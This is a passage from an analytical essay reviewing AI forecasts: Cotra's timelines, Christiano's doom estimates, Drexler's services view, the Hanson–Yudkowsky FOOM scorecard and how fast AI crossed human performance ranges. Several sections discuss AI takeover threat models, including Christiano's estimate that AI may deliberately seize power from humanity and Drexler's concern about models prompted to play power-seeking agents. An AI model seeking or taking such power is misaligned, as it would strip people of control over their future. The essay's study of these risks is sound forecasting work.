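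This also reduced the amount of computation that training seemed to need. Cotra's estimate depended on how long a model must work before each training example gives it feedback. A language model gets feedback on every token, which she counted as about one second of thought. She had believed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that this would require training examples lasting several hours each. For the same number of examples, one-hour examples take 3,600 times as much computation as one-second examples. Since automating AI research did not seem to require such efficient learning, she could give more weight to simply scaling up language models.

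The fifth and sixth reasons on her list were evidence from AI systems. Deep learning had not stalled in those two years, but this raised her confidence only modestly because she had already put 80% probability on the assumption that the methods of 2020 would scale. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted, and she was unsure how much weight to give that. Her last reason was that her figure for computation per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. That error equals about eight years of the hardware trend she had projected, but correcting it moves her forecast by less than eight years because spending and algorithms were improving too.

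One discovery, however, pushed Cotra's forecast later. Early in 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla had shown that a network of a given size does best with far more training text than GPT-3 had received. Commenters could not see how more efficient training could delay anything. The forecast moved later because Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so the finding meant that this model would need more data. If she had fixed the level of performance instead, the finding would have brought the date forward. One commenter doubted that she should fix the size at all. He had a point, since brains and language models learn so differently that a rule about one may reveal little about the other.

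A more serious objection concerned the lower bar itself. One commenter argued that computation often holds back AI research more than labour does, and that the benchmark records she cited came from fairly simple techniques with a massive amount of computation. If people's work accounts for a share f of the time that research takes, and AI makes that work instantaneous, the field speeds up by a factor of

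1 / (1 − f)

A tenfold speedup requires f to be 90%. If half the time is spent waiting for experiments to run, the speedup is only twofold, and her ten years become five. The answer depends on how well faster researchers could make do with fewer or smaller experiments, and her post did not settle this.

Cotra did not come to believe in claim D. She still rejected some arguments for short timelines, including the idea that developers would stumble on "a deep core of intelligence" and cause a jump in generality. A commenter replied that the ability to automate AI development looked like a central example of such a core, since it makes so many other abilities easier to get. She disagreed because coding models already automated small parts of a researcher's work. She expected later models to automate larger parts, perhaps quickly, without a long quiet period before "something snaps into place".

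She also explained what would show that AI learns as efficiently as people do, which Yudkowsky had not managed to do when Ngo pressed him. GPT-3's few-shot learning did not count, because a bilingual person who sees two translated sentences understands the task at once. EfficientZero's two hours of Atari did not count either, since a person needs perhaps 15 to 60 seconds to see what is going on in such a game. She would be impressed if a model trained on various video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours, or if a model handled language well after reading only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime. People can run both tests, and neither requires the AI to discover anything that humans don't know.

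She gave 10% by 2026, about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These figures imply an odd pattern, in which the probability per year fell in the late 2020s, rose to 3.75% in the late 2030s and dropped to 1% in the 2040s. She defended the decline after 2040 by arguing that spending on AI could not keep growing so fast forever. When a commenter called the 2026 figure weird, she agreed that it looked a bit high.

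She acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large change would make people doubt that her earlier view had been reasonable, which gave her a motive to move slowly. But most of her friends already expected AI soon, and a short timeline made her choice of career look better. A reader commenting on *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* noted that she had changed about five parts of the model and that every change shortened her timelines. The reader took this as a sign of how much freedom the model allows, but admitted that it did not prove any social motive.

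Cotra has kept moving toward shorter timelines since then. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from late 2023, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. The dialogue also included estimates of 4 years from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and 40 from Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. By 2026 Cotra worked at METR, an organization that measures the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software task they complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. In January she guessed that the time horizon, then about 5 hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

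In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and expected AI's time horizon to exceed 100 hours by December. She had assumed two doublings a year, which fitted the period since 2019. The pace since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone 54. She kept her 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026, meaning that a company that fired its entire technical staff would see progress slow by only 25%. But for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule this out soon. The "again" in her title refers to the danger Yudkowsky had described to Patel.

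### Christiano's numbers before and after GPT-4

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for despair, and Christiano replied that month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He began by agreeing that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that systems capable of catastrophe could plausibly exist soon. He also thought people would probably not agree about the danger until it was already serious, and that there might be no "fire alarm", an event that convinces everyone at once.

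Christiano still expected more continuous progress than Yudkowsky did, but he now said plainly that visible progress need not produce agreement, which weakens the hope that a gradual takeoff would give people time to react. One commenter thought that if Christiano put the chance of a singularity by 2030 at 50% instead of 15%, he would also have to expect a faster takeoff, weaker governments and a bigger lead for one project.

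He published more detailed figures on 27 April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4 came out, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets them out. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI:

22% (AI takeover) + 9% (most people die for other reasons) + 15% (other ways of ruining it) = 46%

He estimated that most people would die in half of the takeovers, so his total for most people dying was 11% + 9%, or 20%. The day before GPT-4's release, Astral Codex Ten had reported his estimate of extinction risk as 10–20%. The two questions differ slightly, but the figures are close enough that GPT-4 does not seem to have changed his estimate much. The 46% is higher mainly because it covers more outcomes, including permanent dictatorships that kill nobody.

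Christiano later became less confident in a slow takeoff. In 2022 he gave it about 70%, against 30% for a fast one. According to a commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) who had spoken to him a few days earlier, he now gives it only 40%, by his own definition of slow. This cuts the odds of a slow takeoff by a factor of 3.5, more than the shift to even odds he had said he would make if an AI won Olympiad gold. The commenter doesn't give Christiano's reasons, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the Olympiad, from coding agents or from the failure of world output to speed up.

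### Drexler's services in a single network

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general AI would be a system of many components rather than one mind. Each component would have a bounded task, and the system could also develop new components. He called this "Comprehensive AI Services" and expected AI research to speed up through many such services, without any single AI rewriting itself.

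GPT-2 appeared a month after Drexler's report, and in 2023 he reviewed the report section by section in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, using GPT-4 to draft the summaries. He admitted that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, but a single model could now translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He had also argued that a single general agent would be too complex to build, because it would have to compress so many functions into one system. Language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this argument, he wrote. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and he expected people to build them.

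He kept the rest of his view, in which the same broad model could be adapted to many bounded jobs. He took GPT-4 as evidence that learning and acting are separate, since a model can learn an enormous amount from text without pursuing goals. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a structured group of AI systems with limited roles. He also thought the use of AI to train other AI, for instance by generating data or giving feedback, matched his expectation that AI would improve without any one system modifying itself.

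In the discussion under *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, two readers disagreed about whether GPT-4 had refuted Drexler. One defended him, arguing that GPT-4 is a bounded service that does not plot with its copies, but granted that it is highly general and not very modular, which counts against Drexler. The other replied that millions of copies of GPT-4 are millions of AIs only in a trivial sense, because Yudkowsky had also expected an AI to copy itself, and that in the sense that matters there were only a handful. The second reader has the stronger argument. Drexler's theory was that general ability comes from combining many narrower parts, but a single network learned many of the abilities of those parts at once.

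Drexler and Yudkowsky had therefore made related mistakes. Drexler expected breadth to require many components and Yudkowsky expected it to require a core, but a large network trained on text acquired considerable breadth without anyone deliberately building in either. They also drew different conclusions from such a network's ability to play many characters. Yudkowsky worried about the system playing them. Drexler worried that someone could prompt a model to play a power-seeking agent, and he expected badly behaved humans to be the main threat.

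### Caplan's exam

Among the sceptics of AI progress, the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, made the clearest reversal. He gave his midterm exam to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022, and it earned a D. He then bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recorded in *On overexcitable children* in March 2023. Caplan admitted on Twitter that he had been wrong, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf." He did not yet concede the bet, because of a technicality.

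Caplan had won dozens of earlier bets, so losing this one hurt his record. The test was fair in one important respect, because GPT-4's training data ended before he made the exam public. The model could not simply have memorized the answers, although its training data surely included many similar questions. The exam resembled the economics textbook test that Yudkowsky had rejected in 2021 as unlike the way GPT-3 learned. Caplan could not easily make that objection to questions he had written himself for people he had taught.

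His error, like Christiano's about the Olympiad, was about speed, but it was larger. He had allowed nearly six years for something that took three months. The A in economics does little to settle his older wager with Yudkowsky, who had given him even odds, not entirely seriously, that the world would end by 2030.

Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, so he was not a neutral observer. He predicted that people would change their minds one at a time, each when an AI succeeded at a task they had designed and cared about. Bill Gates described a similar experience. In September 2022 he watched OpenAI's model correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced school biology exam, and an outside expert gave its full exam the top score.

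Other critics saw nothing to retract. Aaronson aimed his post partly at the linguist Noam Chomsky. It was a satire in which parents in Ohio explain to their children that the Wright brothers' machine only seems to fly. A reader replied that this misrepresented Chomsky. The reader said Chomsky accepted that language models could be very useful, and used one himself to transcribe speech, but claimed they would explain little about how humans produce language. If the reader is right, GPT-4's exam results don't bear on Chomsky's view, because a machine can do well on an exam by a method quite unlike ours.

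Another reader thought current AI was like aircraft before the Wright brothers, still lacking the equivalent of the airfoil. This is claim D made by a sceptic, and it has the same weakness, since the reader did not name anything that AI would be unable to do without that discovery. A third reader was more specific, and expected language models to produce little that was new except by lucky recombination. He also thought general AI would need separate modules for logic, for generating ideas and for supervising the rest, but the language models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 did not need a separate module for logic.

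Aaronson also explained why language models fail at arithmetic with long numbers, a failure critics often cited. A single pass through a model performs a fixed amount of computation, so it will get sums wrong once the numbers are long enough. If the model writes down its intermediate steps, each new pass can use what the previous ones wrote, and the total computation grows with the length of the working. The remaining limit is how much text the model can read at once, which was between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens for the GPT models of the time. In Yudkowsky's 2021 comparison, the person multiplying six-digit numbers could work on paper, an advantage GPT-3 lacked when it answered in one go.

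## Scoring the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate against language models, 2022–2023

In late 2021, before GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky claimed that he had come off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, given how history went. He said that, judging by the language people used at the time, AlphaGo and AlphaZero were surprising on Hanson's view. He also cited GPT-3. By his account, Hanson had thought developers would have to train systems on many separate domains, while Yudkowsky had pointed out that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". GPT-3 was simpler in design than Yudkowsky had expected a general system to be, and it generalized better, so he concluded that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer".

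GPT-3 counted against Hanson's view, but it had also surprised Yudkowsky, who called the surprise unpleasant. He could now imagine that scaling alone would bring AI to human level or somewhat beyond. This made his argument to Hanson that recursive self-improvement would make fast progress possible less necessary. It also made it more plausible to him that AI might stay for a while at levels short of superintelligence.

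### The 2023 scorecard

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, is the fullest attempt to check the claim. It reviewed about 700 pages of debate from 2008 to 2013 and picked out predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived. It phrased each prediction so that Yudkowsky would agree and Hanson would disagree, then credited it to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

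| Prediction | Grader's verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Cyc is not a promising approach to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI comes before brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs won't be able to exchange what they have learned easily | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help another much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computation | Hanson |
| Human content matters little next to the right architecture | Hard to call |
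| Simple architectures generalize very well | Yudkowsky probably never predicted it |

The grader concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though a reader could reasonably see anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Counting rows exaggerates his lead, because his three wins all came from the field settling on one kind of network that improves with more computation.

### Hand-coded knowledge

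In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that, apart from a little mathematics, "the rest of Cyc is bogus". By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, might have collected the wrong content or used the wrong format. Language models do far more than Cyc without using anything from it. The grader gave the point to Yudkowsky, while noting that Cyc still has customers and that people can audit its conclusions.

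If anything, the grader was too kind to Hanson. One commenter recalled Hanson's view as implying that deep learning couldn't work at all, because each skill would need its own engineering. Another reader found two sharper statements in the debate. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, which proved false. He had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture", and developments since 2020 count heavily against that claim.

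AI systems in 2025 and 2026 use one large body of hand-coded knowledge, the library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. But AlphaProof started from a language model that had learned from raw data and then practised writing Lean, the reverse of the order Hanson expected.

### Simple architectures and large content

The debate over content concerned how much of humanity's existing knowledge an AI would need. In 2011 Yudkowsky argued that the right architecture lets humans outcompete animals with a head start of millions of years. Hanson thought that a group of better-designed humans, isolated in a forest, would still lose to the rest of humanity because the rest of humanity has more accumulated culture.

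Yudkowsky later took AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, as confirmation that "our accumulated skills are crap". Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. The grader replied to Yudkowsky that the programs playing the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had both needed human data to get started. This is true of the StarCraft II program, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself. People did design its rewards and script some of its choices.

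The grader's better evidence was GPT-4, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing. If language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for the future of general AI, Hanson gains a little. A commenter would have given him the point outright, since the most useful systems of 2023 mostly imitated human experts. The case looks more even now. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that improved its mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning, without examples of human reasoning at that stage. Hanson was right about the starting point, since the model was first pretrained on human text, but Yudkowsky can point to how much it then improved through practice.

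The grader searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but could not find the argument about simple architectures that Yudkowsky remembered making. The closest match was his claim that perhaps ten insights, or even one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level. Hanson thought useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community. The grader sided with Hanson on this point and cited Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

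A commenter objected that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in computation and the engineering needed to use it. He bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with very simple code and at most two new insights. That forecast has held up fairly well. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, a transformer of nearly standard design with 70 billion parameters, which roughly matched the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks. Yudkowsky's low estimate of the number of insights needed therefore looks better than it did in 2023. However, turning so few insights into capable systems took a great deal of computation, which he had said would not be necessary.

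### Brain emulation

Hanson thought it slightly more likely that people would scan a human brain and run it on a computer before they wrote a general AI. Yudkowsky expected AI first. The grader gave Yudkowsky the point but considered it minor because both men had been very unsure about dates. If Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 80%, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 0.80 / 0.45, or about 1.8 to 1, which is less than one bit.

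The verdict is safer now because brain emulation still looks far off. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. Even a complete wiring diagram is far from a working emulation. This hurts Hanson's later forecasts more than his score in the debate, since he wrote a whole book about an economy of emulated people. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander thought slow progress toward emulation probably made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008, and said that Christiano had taken over as the main defender of gradual takeoff.

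### Sharing, computation and local progress

The remaining predictions concern whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if two AIs of the same design learned about apples separately, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge as people learned what works, which would make sharing easier. The grader pointed out that nearly everyone now uses transformers, that developers attach image networks to language models, and that averaging the parameters of two versions of an image generator gives a sensible mixture.

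Commenters disputed this verdict more than any other. One said that exchanging knowledge between two language models was "approximately impossible", except by training one on the other's output. Another replied that averaging works for language models if they share their initial parameters and early training. Models from rival companies don't meet that condition. A third thought Yudkowsky should win because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse almost nothing.

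Training models on other models' output has since become more important than this exchange suggests. Along with its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it built on Alibaba's and Meta's models and trained on text that R1 generated. Knowledge passed between companies' models as ordinary text, so nobody had to translate one network's internals into another's. Yudkowsky was right about the internals, but Hanson argued that sharing would spread progress, and sharing text does this well enough.

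Yudkowsky also wrote that the improvements an AI makes to itself "are likely to stay local". The grader called this clearly wrong, because a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. A commenter suspected that the grader had misread the passage. The objection is fair because Yudkowsky was describing an AI that rewrites its own code, while the improvements to transformers came from people, who often publish them.

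It is easier to check how long a new method stays private. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, with comparable results and a description of its training method. Such a short lead makes a two-year FOOM in one project hard to believe, but it is much weaker evidence against a FOOM that takes weeks or hours.

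On computation, Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Hanson expected AI to succeed when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The grader sided firmly with Hanson. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was important mainly because running on graphics chips allowed it to be much larger. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase.

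One commenter imagined sending either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008, and thought the papers would do more good. Another pointed out that a language model can run on a laptop once somebody has trained it. The difference between training and running is large. If a good desktop of 2008 did about 5 × 10^10 operations a second, then for GPT-3:

Training: 3.1 × 10^23 ÷ (5 × 10^10) ≈ 6 × 10^12 seconds, or about 200,000 years

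Running: 3.5 × 10^11 ÷ (5 × 10^10) = 7 seconds per token

GPT-3 would not have fitted in that desktop's memory, but some models from 2025 with about 4 billion parameters would, and they outperform GPT-3 on most tests. Yudkowsky's estimate was about running a mind, so it looks less absurd than the grader suggests. It is still far from confirmed, because such models are far below human level overall and, as a reply to the laptop comment noted, they don't keep learning as they run. His larger mistake was about how people would find the algorithm. He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", but finding it took huge training runs.

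Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that the heavy use of computation reflected the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not a basic fact about computer science. This may be true, but no result from the past decade could count against it. The grader also thought that Yudkowsky's call to ban large clusters of chips made little sense if he still believed that algorithms were the key. But the two positions are consistent, because he had already said that if AI came soon, it would probably come from methods like the present ones.

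### Hanson after ChatGPT

Hanson (2023) did not share the alarm that followed ChatGPT. He wrote in *AI risk, again* on 3 March, eleven days before GPT-4 came out, that language models had "spooked a great many". He described "worriers" who thought such a model might have killed everyone and who wanted regulation to slow AI until researchers could control it.

The grader reported that Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky above 99%. Commenters disputed the comparison. One recalled Hanson giving about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Another noted that Hanson could regard a future in which AIs replace humans as a good one, while Yudkowsky would call it doom. If so, they disagree partly about values, which evidence from language models could not settle.

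*Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* gives another reason why Hanson is hard to score. The host of a later debate with Hanson, intended as a follow-up to the one in 2008, said that he could imitate most guests' positions because they were compact, but that Hanson's was a "reinforced lattice" of connected claims, each backed by studies. Someone with such a view can lose one claim, as Hanson did with Cyc, and keep most of the others.

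### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

The scorecard covers a single debate. A year earlier, Garfinkel (2022), a researcher on AI governance, had looked at Yudkowsky's career as a whole in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel argued that readers should give his risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He gave six examples, which he openly described as cherry-picked:

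- In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and extinction to follow by default.
- In 2001 he guessed that his own small team's AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In the FOOM debate he confidently expected sudden, local progress with little computation.
- By the early 2010s he put the risk of doom at around 50%, on arguments that relied heavily on a fast takeoff.
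- He treated theorems about rational choice as strong evidence of how advanced AI would behave.
- He had not publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. The 1999 forecast is his best evidence because, like the current one, it predicted that a new technology would soon kill everyone unless a few people prevented it. Only two of his six examples, the forecasts from 1999 and 2001, have clearly failed, so his evidence is weaker than the length of the list implies. In a later comment, Garfinkel said he might drop the example about rational choice and that he had not done enough to defend his conclusion about deference. He had first meant to argue that some dramatic, overconfident belief guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he couldn't be sure that his examples were representative.

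Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote up to 2001, and that the text from that year called its dates "only a guess". They also quoted a dialogue in which he brings up his own 1999 forecasts and calls his younger self "plainly and simply wrong". These replies weaken the sixth example, but Garfinkel was asking specifically for an account of what the failures had taught Yudkowsky about forecasting extinction.

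Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky at length, agreed that he was overconfident but rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. He wrote that people who break new ground will inevitably have a mixed track record. He would correct for the overconfidence and still give Yudkowsky's general view more weight than almost anyone else's, because choosing which ideas to take seriously matters more than exact probabilities. Shah replied that the probabilities do matter when people allocate money. Work to prevent extinction by pandemic keeps more than half its value if the risk of AI killing everyone is below 50%, but it is useful in only one future in 10,000 if that risk is 99.99%.

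Others stressed that Yudkowsky had been early. One commenter thought that between about 2004 and 2014 he had been the best person in the world to listen to about the risks of general AI, though the commenter later added that Bostrom had probably been slightly better. Garfinkel agreed that pioneers usually deserve some extra weight. But he said the first person to take a theory seriously is not always the best judge of whether it is true, and that someone can be early by being more confident than the evidence allows. Events since 2022 have made Yudkowsky's early belief in the importance of AI look very good, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the risk of extinction is nearer 5% or 99%.

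### Why the graders disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the debate. Yudkowsky wins on "a few insights" if the phrase means a simple design, and Hanson wins if it means that progress comes from a few breakthroughs. "Sharing" can mean copying parameters, training on another model's output, or publishing a method, and the winner depends on the meaning. One reviewer of the scorecard wrote that if people still argue over how a forecast turned out, "it might have been astrology the whole time", by which he meant the skill of writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions.

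Graders also apply this standard unevenly. One critic dismissed Yudkowsky's claim to a good record because he had not given probabilities that anyone could score, but welcomed Garfinkel's essay, which judges him by equally imprecise statements. A defender of Yudkowsky reasonably objected to this inconsistency.

Another commenter thought only two results were clear. He said Yudkowsky was right about short timelines and very general architectures, while Hanson was right about the importance of computation, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world. In each case, he thought the other man had been "clearly super wrong". I find this more useful than the scorecard's total, though Yudkowsky deserves less credit for timelines, because he said in the debate that neither he nor Hanson knew which decade AI would arrive in.

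The scorecard also leaves out each man's main forecast, because neither has been tested. AI systems in 2026 still do most of their research under human direction, so they have not reached the point at which Yudkowsky expected FOOM. The economic boom that Hanson expected has not begun.

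## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

By the summer of 2025, language models had been near human level, though unevenly, for at least two years. In August, Yudkowsky replied to a Twitter post that said the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart with the village idiot beside Einstein was "completely wrong". "I agree that I underestimated this distance," he wrote, partly blaming youthful idealism. In his defense, he said that his peers had made few clear bets against him, and that he had won the one they made on this subject, over the Olympiad. He added that the stretch had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both OpenAI models from 2024.

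Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI-safety group Redwood Research, copied the reply to LessWrong. He called the chart the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his allies had been about AI, and said they had never publicly reckoned with it. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he meant. Scholl understood the 2008 essay to say that the differences between familiar minds tell us little about how far intelligence can go, and he thought nothing in the past eight years had contradicted that. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky told Shlegeris he didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and had not been thinking of the space above Einstein.

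So the concession is about claim C, the speed of the crossing, and does not affect claim A, the room above humans. Its effect on claim B is less clear, because Yudkowsky spoke of a distance and then explained it as a time, as he had done with Go in 2021, and a long crossing can mean either a wide range or slow progress. Shlegeris's complaint about silence was a little unfair, since Yudkowsky had told Patel in 2023 that GPT-4 was staying near human level longer than he had pictured.

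The 7% figure corresponds to 5.25 of the 75 years, almost exactly the time between GPT-3's release and Yudkowsky's reply. If the crossing began with GPT-4o, it had lasted only fifteen months by then, or 1.7% of the 75 years. On the illustrative scale with the village idiot at 100 and Einstein at 105, steady progress from zero to Einstein would spend 4.8% of its time (5/105) between the two. Bostrom's claim that the last stretch would be short compared with everything before it therefore seems to hold, provided that the crossing is nearly over.

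The claim looks much worse as a prediction about calendar time. Alexander once illustrated a "hard takeoff" with a hypothetical AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, by 1 February. A former MIRI employee recalled in the LessWrong thread that he had understood Yudkowsky to be predicting days, weeks or months between an AI that could do almost no intellectual work and one that could overpower humanity. He thought many of the predictions MIRI's circle made at the time only make sense on that assumption. Another commenter said he would still call the curve nearly vertical even if the crossing took another ten years, with two theoretical breakthroughs and a slump in between. He is right on a chart of the whole history of life, but ten years, unlike a month, is enough time to pass laws and test several generations of models.

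### Chess, Go and photographs

People had noted AI's slow crossing of the human range before 2025. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had written an essay, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) cites as an example of an argument for slow takeoff. In one of the 2021 conversations between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman said that AIs had taken decades to cross the range of human competence in many domains, even though people were working on those domains throughout. He took this as significant evidence that AI would develop more smoothly than modern humans had, and linked to AI Impacts' studies.

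Those studies all estimate when a program first performed like a human beginner and when one first surpassed the best humans. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the range begins at a rating of 800, which a program seems to have reached in 1957. It ends 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 doesn't mark the end, because winning one match doesn't make a program the stronger player overall. The start date is uncertain because it comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source, and another unsourced graph has a machine above 1000 by about 1950. An error of several years would still leave the crossing at roughly half a century.

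Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range, from some time before 1987 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. The early date comes from informed guesses by a Go programmer and a wiki, because the first programs rarely played in tournaments. Yudkowsky's "couple of years" for Go is about fifteen times shorter because it covered only the top part of the range.

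AI crossed the human range much faster in image classification, taking three years. The ImageNet test allows five guesses at a photograph's category. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five volunteers, some of them friends of the staff, scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with a score of 84.7%. The better of two people who had practised on the categories set the upper mark of 94.9%, which a network beat in 2015. However, nobody classifies photographs professionally the way some people play chess, so a very talented and dedicated person might have scored considerably higher.

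Passing that mark also does not mean that machines see as well as people. In January 2024, AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still outperformed object-recognition models in real applications, even though the models did well on standard test sets, including some with images chosen to be hard for machines. One reason for this gap was that nobody had measured how difficult each image was for a person.

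Detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar, is an unusual case because AI started near specialist level. Doctors diagnose the disease from photographs of the eye. Fourteen specialists, on average, caught 82% of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 95% of the healthy ones. A program from 1996 caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it found more disease but raised over three times as many false alarms. In 2016 a Google system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, which put it level with eight ophthalmologists in the same test. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes this as taking about ten years, but the two programs are twenty years apart.

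AI Impacts (2020) also found that StarCraft programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level, and that English draughts programs took more than thirty.

Yudkowsky could answer that crossings are getting shorter. In the 2021 conversation he imagined Christiano offering to bet that the time from human-level to superhuman performance would keep falling, and himself objecting that this trend was *his*. The four studies with usable dates do seem to show it:

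| Task | AI enters the range | AI leaves it | Years taken | Longest crossing a 2020 study could have found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 63 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | over 33 |
| Eye disease | 1996, near expert level | 2016 | 20 | 24 |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | 8 |

The last column casts doubt on the trend toward faster crossings. When a study includes only finished crossings, later starts are bound to look faster, because a crossing that began in 2012 and finished by 2020 cannot have taken more than eight years. A fair count would follow every task from the day AI entered the human range, including those where progress stalled. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also points out that researchers test some programs only against experts, so there is no way to know when those programs passed a beginner.

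### Mathematics and long tasks since 2023

The studies above concern programs that each did one thing. Language models do many, and two measurements show how fast they have moved.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part, meant to resemble research. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets, since Epoch's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but corrections could not plausibly account for so large a rise in fourteen months.

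AI crossed this benchmark quickly, but the benchmark doesn't span the human range. Most adults would score zero on Tier 4, as would many mathematicians on problems outside their speciality. The result is evidence against one explanation for a slow crossing, that progress is hardest at the top of the human range. In mathematics, AI moved through the top of the range quickly, at least on problems with checkable answers.

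METR's time horizons, the lengths of software task that AI agents complete half the time, cover a longer period. METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a modelling assumption, which cut recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time. Later estimates, by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic among others, put the doubling time at roughly four months.

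In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". It warned that measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, are unreliable with its current tasks.

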